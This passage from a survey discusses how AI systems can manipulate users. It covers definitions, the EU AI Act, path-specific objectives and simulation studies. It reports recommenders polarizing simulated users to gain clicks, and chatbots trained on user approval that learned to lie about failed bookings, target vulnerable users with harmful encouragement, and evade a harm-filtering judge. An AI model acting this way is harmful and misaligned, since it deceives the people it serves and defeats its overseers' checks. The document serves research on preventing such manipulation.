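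They use "intent" to mean that observers can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and they don't claim that the system has a mind. They describe one definition, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which a system intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and had no option with a higher expected payoff according to its own model of the world. Checking this requires access to that world model, which is rarely available for a language model.

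A behavioural test for intent is easier to run. Researchers can change how people react and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. A flood service that raised its announced figure from 50% to 70% when the households' threshold rose would show intent by this test. The service in the original example would not pass, because it kept announcing 50%, although it had misled the same households. But a definition that left out intent could wrongly count random actions as manipulation, since systems often try such actions during training and one could be hidden and harmful by chance.

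Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. Researchers can measure covertness by asking people what they noticed, but people may be mistaken, and some tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. Researchers can also test how well people predict what the system will do. Few users could predict a recommender well, so by that measure nearly every recommender is covert.

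The opposite problem arises with someone who knows exactly how a video feed keeps them watching and still cannot stop. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agree with the philosophers Benn and Lazar that people can be manipulated in ways they are aware of and understand. "Coercion" is a poor name for this case because, in the definition that Carroll and colleagues use, coercion leaves the victim only one acceptable choice, and this viewer could close the app at any time.

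An action is usually said to harm someone if they would have been better off without it, so researchers measuring harm must estimate how the person would have fared otherwise. A definition of manipulation that requires harm excludes manipulation that benefits its target. For example, making people organ donors unless they object greatly increases registrations, largely because changing a default takes effort. Many people approve of the result, but the method still relies on people's inertia rather than their judgment.

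### Philosophical accounts

Philosophers have mainly studied manipulation between people. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Other accounts, which Noggle has reviewed, describe it as influence that bypasses reason, or as trickery that leads a person into error. These accounts disagree about some simple cases:

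| Case | Hidden influence? | Bypassed reasoning? | Induced error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood service announces 50% when the risk is 30% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone mentions real plane crashes to keep a friend off a flight | Yes | Partly, through fear | Yes, if the friend now overrates the risk |
| A poster shows diseased lungs to a smoker who already knows the danger | No | Yes | No |
| A feed holds a viewer who understands it and wants to stop | No | Yes | No |

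The households in the flood example reasoned correctly from a false number, so an account that defines manipulation as bypassing reasoning does not cover this deception. True statements can also manipulate, as in the plane crash example. The poster and the feed have the same answers in every column, though many people would accept the poster and object to the feed. One difference is that the smoker may want help to quit, while the feed works against what the viewer wants.

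Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with a mind. Baron's account, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, assumes the least about what the manipulator knows. Manipulators need not realise they are manipulating anyone, as long as they pursue some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. That fits fairly well with a system trained to maximise clicks, if something can pursue an aim without having a mind.

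### The European Union's legal test

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the first draft covered only subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, and the European Parliament proposed adding manipulative and deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

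The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that must all be met for the article's prohibition to apply. First, someone must sell, supply or use the AI system. Second, the system must employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, the techniques must have the aim or effect of substantially distorting people's behaviour by weakening their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. Fourth, the resulting behaviour must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

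The law therefore requires harm but not human intent. The Commission's examples include a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, and one that exploits training on human feedback, whether or not its provider wanted this. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues' paper for the first example. But "merely incidental" manipulation does not count as a purposeful technique if the provider took suitable precautions. The guidelines give no sharp test for distinguishing incidental from learned manipulation, though evidence that training rewarded the behaviour would presumably help a regulator tell them apart.

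The influence doesn't always have to be covert either. The ban can cover people who notice the influence but cannot resist it, so it could protect the viewer who wants to stop watching, provided the harm was significant. To judge whether harm is significant, the European Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people affected are. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water, which could lead to a heart attack. Bruises or passing discomfort normally wouldn't count as significant harm.

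The flood service's 50% announcement would probably count as a deceptive technique, and it changed what people did. But a needless night away from home is unlikely to count as significant harm, so the service would probably not breach this article. A system can manipulate people in the ordinary sense without breaking this law, and other laws, such as consumer protection law, still apply to it.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The amendment didn't roll back any rule already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

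### Removing credit for changing the user

Incentives are the easiest of the four criteria for a developer to change. A causal influence diagram helps to find them. It uses arrows to show which things affect which, and it marks the system's decisions and the quantities it must maximize. A simple diagram for a video service has two routes from an output to a reward:

- today's video → click today
- today's video → user's tastes → clicks on later days

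A diagram allows an incentive to control something if a path runs from the system's decision through that thing to the reward. In this diagram, the user's tastes lie on such a path, but whether changing them would increase the reward depends on the specific probabilities and reward values.

Suppose a user clicks on nature films 60% of the time and on angry political clips 50% of the time. Being shown one angry clip raises the rate for angry clips to 90% from the next day. If the service counts only today's clicks, it should show the nature film. Over two days, showing a nature film each day gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 clicks on average, and showing an angry clip each day gets 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The angry clips lose the service 0.1 clicks on the first day and gain it 0.3 on the second, so the two-day objective rewards it for changing the user.

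Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the credit for this route. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what the system should want for it and if deliberate action could easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method scores each action by

the average total reward if the system takes the action, but the delicate state develops as it would have under a default action

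In the video example, suppose the user's tastes would have stayed the same by default. The two angry clips now score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the nature films still score 1.2, so the service shows nature films. The system can still respond to changes it didn't cause. If a friend gets the user hooked on angry clips, the service will detect the change and show more of those clips.

The method deliberately gives the system a false model of how people will react, so the system plans as though its videos could not change anyone. It does not penalize the system for changing the user or instruct it to keep tastes constant.

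A path-specific objective directly reduces the agent's reward, here by 0.2 clicks. The loss is larger in an example by Farquhar and colleagues, where an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round and gets 1. If the person has already fallen in, this agent takes the short path without helping them out, because the method removes the incentive for good influence along with the bad. Similarly, an AI maths tutor would have no reason to teach if its developers treated the student's knowledge as delicate.

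Deciding what is delicate is therefore a moral choice. Developers must also draw the right causal diagram, measure things such as beliefs, and estimate how the user would have developed under the default policy. They generally cannot identify the effect over more than one step from experiments without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or freezing that state at its current value.

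Even with a perfect estimate, a system can still change people without being rewarded for it. Suppose a second user clicks on angry clips 70% of the time and nature films 60% of the time. The path-specific objective favours angry clips because this user already prefers them. Watching them then raises the user's click rate for angry clips to 90%, as it did for the first user.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. In a simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Researchers can show that a state is unstable by finding one harmful example, but they have no general way to prove that it is stable.

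### When the person's preferences change

Path-specific objectives don't settle whether a change in someone's preferences is good or bad. Assistance games don't either, because they assume that what the person wants, θ, never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, θ stands for the person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world, and the reward for the same event, R_θ, can depend on θ.

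In their two-state example, a man called Bob either dislikes conspiracy videos or believes in them. Each day, the system can show him such videos, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which makes him a sceptic again. As a sceptic he values a day of conspiracy videos at −100, and as a believer he values it at +100. Suppose a day without them is worth 0 to him either way, and that he starts as a sceptic. The value of three days of videos depends on which of his preferences count:

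| Preferences used to judge all three days | Videos every day | No videos |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier: Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Current: Bob's on each day | +100 | 0 |
| Later: Bob's at the end | +300 | 0 |

Leaving Bob alone is the best choice only if the system is judged by his earlier preferences. If his current preferences count, converting him loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each day after that, so it produces a net gain over three days. If his later preferences count, converting him produces a net gain even over a single day. But if Bob is already a believer when the system first meets him, all three rules favour showing him the videos, and judging by earlier preferences gives the system a reason to win him back if he ever loses interest.

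Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these rules. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning counts each click as it happens, which is close to using current preferences. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to using later preferences, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. A developer who learns a reward model once and then trains against it may be using earlier preferences. These matches are approximate and can change with the details of the training.

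The same table could describe swimming lessons that Bob dreads at first and then comes to love. Many people would welcome that change, even though it may seem obvious in the case of the videos that Bob's later preferences shouldn't count. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, no rule based only on them can allow the lessons and rule out the videos.

A system that serves someone's earlier preferences can also change that person in a way they later regret. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still judges by his old ambition.

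Shortening the system's horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon can remove the incentive to influence people, as it did with the angry clips, but it can also leave out the later harm from influence. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. A long horizon can create an incentive to influence people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved this for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the long-run average reward after the change can be higher than the best available without it, a system that counts current preferences over a long enough horizon will cause the change.

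They compared eight objectives in all. The other five also fail in some cases:

| Objective | How it judges | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | It still pushes Derek into poetry, and it cannot aim for preferences better than those |
| Constrained | By current preferences, while forbidding any change in how preferences develop | It often permits only inaction |
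| One-step | By current preferences, one step ahead | It chooses clickbait |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| Unanimous | By whether every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as good as inaction | In Bob's case it permits only inaction |

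These examples are deliberately small. They prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real users. In them, the system already knows exactly what people want and how their wants will change, so better data about people would not remove the difficulty. Carroll, Foote and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

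### Comparing with no intervention, or asking the person

Several of these objectives depend on a no-intervention baseline, which is how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. People's preferences change anyway, so the baseline avoids attributing every change to the system. One version, tested in simulation, penalises a recommender for moving users' preferences away from what they would have been under random recommendations.

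For Bob, doing nothing is a clear option. For a real video platform, it could mean random videos, the newest videos first, a rival's recommendations or no platform at all. Each of these could lead to different preferences, so the choice of baseline partly determines what counts as influence. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people might also become more politically polarised without the system, and it isn't clear that a developer should treat that as the standard. Using a baseline can also penalise changes that people want.

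Ashton and Franklin make this last objection and argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They propose that systems learn people's preferences about their own preferences (meta-preferences). For example, someone may enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure but wish they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People can also care how their preferences change, and may welcome a taste they acquired through study but resent the same taste if a company gave it to them.

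A system could therefore predict how a recommendation would change the user and ask for consent first. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's contents beforehand. Asking for consent can distinguish Bob's two stories even though their numbers are the same. As a sceptic, Bob would refuse to become a conspiracy theorist, but he might agree to swimming lessons, even though he dreads them, because he would like to enjoy swimming.

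Ashton and Franklin themselves object that a system might change a person's meta-preferences first and then obtain sincere consent to everything else. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though a chronic illness, for instance, can alter them. They don't know how easily a recommender could do so. Consent also depends on the accuracy of the system's response model. If the model wrongly predicts how a video will affect someone, that person will have consented to the predicted change rather than the actual one.

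Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and take the answers into account. But a company that earns money from users' time may have little reason to ask, since it would lose revenue if many of them asked for less. Carroll and colleagues also say that respecting some meta-preferences may be unethical.

### Questions to ask about a system

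No single definition handles all of these cases, but three questions bring out most of what matters about a particular system.

Developers can usually tell whether a system scores higher when the person changes by examining its objective, its time horizon and a causal diagram. Outsiders may have to infer this from the system's behaviour. Such an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since a good maths tutor also scores higher when its students change. Harm can also occur without the incentive, because the second video user's tastes shifted even though the system wasn't rewarded for shifting them.

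**Would the effect survive disclosure?** If the flood service added that the true risk was 30% and that it had said 50% to make people leave, everyone would stay. The adviser who recommends an easier exercise plan could explain the reason, and most patients would probably still follow it. Researchers can test this by telling only half the users what a system is doing and comparing how the two groups respond. They could use the same test on language models that steer people without telling them.

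**Would the person endorse the change?** The answer can depend on when the person is asked. Bob would approve of his new beliefs after three days of videos, so his approval then is weak evidence about whether the system should have shown him the videos. It is better to ask him beforehand as well, and about the method as well as the result. The viewer who cannot stop watching would answer no, even though disclosure wouldn't weaken the feed's effect. By contrast, the flood service's effect would vanish on disclosure, but some households might be glad that it had made them leave.

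## Simulation studies of recommenders and of language models trained on modelled users

In the earlier video example, a service that counted clicks over two days gained by getting a user hooked on angry political clips. The calculation showed that the objective rewarded this strategy, but not that a learning algorithm would find it on its own. To test whether one would, researchers write a program that simulates the user, give an algorithm an objective, and observe what it learns.

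### Learners that shift their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. One example is the steering described earlier, in which a model scored on its predictions makes people easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues studied incentives that exist but normally don't affect an algorithm's behaviour. A developer might believe that a recommender is safe because it optimizes only for the next click. If the developer then changes the training method, the recommender may start to exploit its influence even though its objective has not changed.

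They built two very small tests for this. In one, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it chose in the previous round:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The objective counts only the current round, so the program should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future surroundings, as a recommender might do by shaping a user's tastes. In the other test, the program predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting above 0.5 for one is a poor forecast, but it makes the other easier to predict in the next round.

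Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate had better surroundings and scored higher, so the method copied them more often. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent overwriting.

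Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes failed without any such outer layer. Because the algorithm usually repeated its last choice, it mostly recorded a reward of 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, which made cooperation look at least as good. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, so an objective with a short horizon does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

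As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that any investment benefited a different learner. This largely worked in the small tests but not in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender in which showing an article raised a user's interest in similar ones, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

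The experiment showed that the training method affected how far a recommender exploited the reactions the researchers had programmed in, but only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. Among less accurate recommenders, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Because the reactions were programmed in, the experiment is not evidence that news articles change readers in this way.

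### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender trained to get clicks, whereas Krueger and colleagues' recommender was trained to predict them. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations could not affect the user's preferences.

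The recommender offered each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There were five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Whenever a user saw an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles went up, to a maximum of 75%.

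For roughly the first quarter of the session, the trained recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and after that it mostly showed left-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that it tampered with every user except the centrist.

A rough calculation shows why this gets more clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75%. Those eight get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22, all left-wing, get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

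Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy, which the more complex methods that platforms use might miss. The result also depends on the polarization rule. They based the rule on studies in which people exposed to opposing views on social media became more polarized, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. If opposing articles had made the simulated users more moderate, showing them would not have helped the same algorithm meet the same objective. Simulations of this kind show what an objective rewards, but the harm that appears in them depends on how the researchers programmed the users.

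### Estimating and penalizing preference shifts

One proposed remedy is to model a user's tastes at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts rather than for actual clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model would go out of date. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would still see little about it.

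In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a response model on records of what users had been shown and what they chose. The model estimates each user's preferences and how they would change under a recommender that has not yet been deployed. A company could therefore check a new recommender for such changes before releasing it.

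To decide which shifts were acceptable, they defined a region of "safe shifts" around the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. They then trained a recommender to choose items that the user would value under current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally.

They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Following an economic theory, these users drifted towards preferences that they expected to be easy to satisfy. In some parts of the circle users also chose more predictably, which made them more rewarding to serve. The results below are total values over a session:

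| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by drawing users to one part of the circle. Judged by users' original preferences, their eventual choices had about zero value. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty prevented most of the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss the paper describes as slight. The high scores in the last two columns show that the training achieved its aim, but they are not independent evidence that users were better off, because the recommender was rewarded for those scores.

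For this comparison, the researchers used the true rules governing the simulated users. A real company would have only the learned response model, so they tested that too. Recommenders trained on the learned model behaved much like those in the table. But when the learned model was used for evaluation, it put the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's value under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized recommender higher, so a company could have used it to choose between the two, but a company that approved any recommender with a positive score would have approved the harmful one.

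Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they chose conditions in which a long-horizon recommender would manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings will meet those conditions. Their method also needs a rule for how preferences lead to choices. Their estimates held up when they made that rule somewhat wrong, but they tested this on simulated users.

### Two years of retraining

As the coin example showed, retraining can change behaviour even though it does not reward a model for changing it. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining with eight recommendation algorithms, starting from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Each time a simulated user picked an item, the user took it from the recommended list with a fixed probability, much like an adherence level, and otherwise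 chose for themselves.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether recommenders broaden or narrow what people consume. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few. At the end of the two years, simulated Last.fm users spread their listening more evenly if they followed recommendations more often. On Amazon this effect was small, but the combined purchases of all users became much more concentrated. With one algorithm, the coefficient for the whole market was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did. With the same algorithm, raising the probability of following a recommendation from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

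Over time, however, each user's consumption became less diverse at every adherence level. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop causes this narrowing, and that comparing users only at the end of a simulation hides it.

But the simulated adherence levels included zero, where users ignore the recommendations. If diversity fell there too, recommendations cannot be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which drew 40% of a user's options from things they had already consumed, 40% from bestsellers and only 20% from items they had never tried. Simulated users who tried new items more often might have narrowed their choices less. Comparing adherence levels gives better evidence about recommenders, because only adherence differed.

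### Language models trained on simulated approval

The simulated users in the studies above could only click or choose. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had language models play users who could hold a conversation and rate it. Companies have commercial reasons to train chatbots on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 drew attention to the risk of doing this.

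Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what earned approval. A second copy of the same model usually played the user, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so in one of the four settings:

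| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | A successful booking, though the booking tool always failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the dangers |
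| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model almost always behaved acceptably at the start and could reach better-rated answers only through random variation. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth. They therefore made only some users vulnerable, with background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sound advice.

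Some invented approval rates show why such a small group matters:

| Policy | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the vulnerable only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

If the chatbot had to treat all users alike, the majority's reactions would protect the vulnerable ones. When it can tell vulnerable users from the rest, targeting them raises its average reward however few they are, though with fewer of them the gain is smaller and the targeting is perhaps harder to learn.

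This partly answers the objection that the simulated users are unrealistic, because only a few real users would need to resemble them. The chatbot would also need some way to recognise those users. In the experiment, it read a description of each user's character. The descriptions did not have to call anyone gullible for the result to hold, but they had to differ in some way the model could detect. A deployed chatbot that remembers past conversations might find such differences itself.

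The setting with risky acts is less convincing because the simulated user had a good experience after going ahead with the risky act, which led to better ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They did not use real users in any setting, partly because exposing people to such a chatbot could be unethical. They expected longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but training over ten turns was unstable and produced no clear increase in manipulation.

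### Why filtering sometimes backfired

An outside observer could often see that a conversation was harmful even though the user had liked it. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably.

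In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. However, the training data still included conversations in which the user was happy without a ticket and the judge had not flagged a problem. In many of these, the chatbot had raised doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Training on them taught it to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect than a lie. The chatbot was now being optimized against two response models, the simulated user and the judge, and it learned behaviour that satisfied both.

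The filter failed differently in therapy and politics, where the judge flagged most of the harmful answers but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge let through.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original one, and they showed no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Such tests can't show how the chatbot treats vulnerable users if they never include the cues that mark a user as vulnerable.

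Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The models nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, and often expressed willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. This reasoning looks like evidence of intent, one of the four criteria for manipulation, but Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it because it may not match the process that produces an answer.

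### Reward models that learn from their own effects

In the usual form of training from human feedback, a reward model takes the place of the simulated user. Developers may collect ratings of the latest language model's answers, retrain the reward model on those ratings, and then train the language model again. The language model's answers then affect which answers the next reward model scores highly, whereas the standard theory treats the reward model as fixed.

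Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analysed this loop as a game in which the language model moves first and the reward model responds. They showed that a small change in the language model affects its eventual reward in two ways. The current reward model scores the new answers differently, and the new answers change the reward model at the next retraining. They call the second effect, which standard training ignores, parameter steering.

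Path-specific objectives deliberately remove any credit for a system's own influence, as a safeguard. In this loop, however, Gauthier and colleagues found that ignoring that influence leads to what they call alignment collapse. The language model learns to produce poor answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and feedback on those answers then strengthens the same errors.

Suppose raters tend to approve of confident medical answers because they cannot check them. The reward model learns to favour confidence, so the language model becomes more confident. Raters approve of many of the new answers too, and training on these approvals reinforces the reward model's preference for confidence. This can happen even if no part of the system aims to mislead the raters.

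The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization, puts the missing effect back into the calculation and penalizes the language model for steering the reward model. It prevented collapse in small controlled environments and in training with Llama-3.2-1B, a model much smaller than those in commercial chatbots. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which training from human feedback ends up optimizing a misaligned bias.

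### How far simulated users differ from people

The experiments with chatbots assume that a language model can stand in for a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 451 people and 31 user simulators. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an AI agent helps a customer change a flight or return a purchase. People and simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

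The researchers combined six measures into a score from 0 to 100. For most measures of behaviour, they compared how often people and simulators did something, using the formula

100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of the two rates)

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a similarity score of about 48 on politeness. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

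| Measure | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Amount of information given | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking and expressing doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Rating of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |

The simulators were generally too cooperative. People wrote only a few words in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Simulators tended to supply all the details at once, and when something went wrong, they politely tried another approach, whereas a person might complain. Most general-purpose simulators therefore made the agent look better than it was. The agent solved 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

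Simulators also gave more favourable ratings than people did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, rated the agent higher than people did on human-likeness and on willingness to use it again. Training a system on simulated approval would therefore reward answers that real users like less than the simulator's ratings suggest. However, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task was complete.

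More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and instructions did not easily close the gap between simulators and people. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people in their data, some habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The comparison is limited because the participants were also playing a role (none had really booked the flight) and came from one mostly English-speaking US population. Word counts are also a crude way to detect reactions such as frustration.

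### What the choice of simulator does to an assistant

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulator that sounds unlike a person can still be good enough for training. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, except that each copy talked to a different simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on what real people wrote to chatbots. Other language models judged the conversations and supplied the rewards.

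The assistants' scores, out of 100, depended heavily on who played the user in the test:

| Simulator used in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the role-playing simulator | Trained with the human-data simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Human-data | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained on role-play improved by 20 points when judged with its own simulator and by 12 when judged with the other simulator, but it did not measurably improve with real people. Suh and colleagues had 283 participants write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. Participants preferred the assistant trained on role-play to the original in 50.6% of comparisons. They preferred the assistant trained with the human-data simulator in 58.1% of comparisons against the original and 57.3%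 against the one trained on role-play.

This experiment measures how much harm a misspecified simulator does more directly than a comparison of wording can, because only the simulator varied and people judged the results. It covered small assistants and writing tasks. On a separate benchmark of real users' requests, the human-data simulator had its largest advantage in creative writing and no clear advantage in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on understanding the user.

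On the same benchmark, the role-playing simulator trained somewhat better assistants when each conversation began with a real person's first message, which made the role-play more realistic. Using a larger language model for the role-play did not significantly improve the assistants, but enlarging the human-data simulator did.

A simulator's resemblance to people may not predict its value for training. Suh and colleagues adapted their human-data method from an earlier simulator called UserLM. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a version of UserLM scored 62.0, well below many role-playing models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such specialized simulators do poorly on τ-bench partly because they have difficulty following complicated instructions. Open-ended writing involves fewer such instructions, so a simulator that suits one type of task may be a poor choice for another.

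### Attempts to calibrate simulators

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a limit on how far an inaccurate simulator can mislead its developers. Let δᵢ be the difference between the simulator's and a real user's reply probabilities at turn i, added up over all possible replies. Over a conversation of H turns, an assistant's total reward with real users differs from its total reward in simulation by at most

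R × [Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ₍H₋₁₎]

where R is the largest reward possible in one turn. Early errors count most because they affect everything that follows. If the error is the same size δ at every turn, the limit is 15Rδ for five turns and 55Rδ for ten. Doubling the length of the conversation therefore nearly quadruples it. This is a worst case, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

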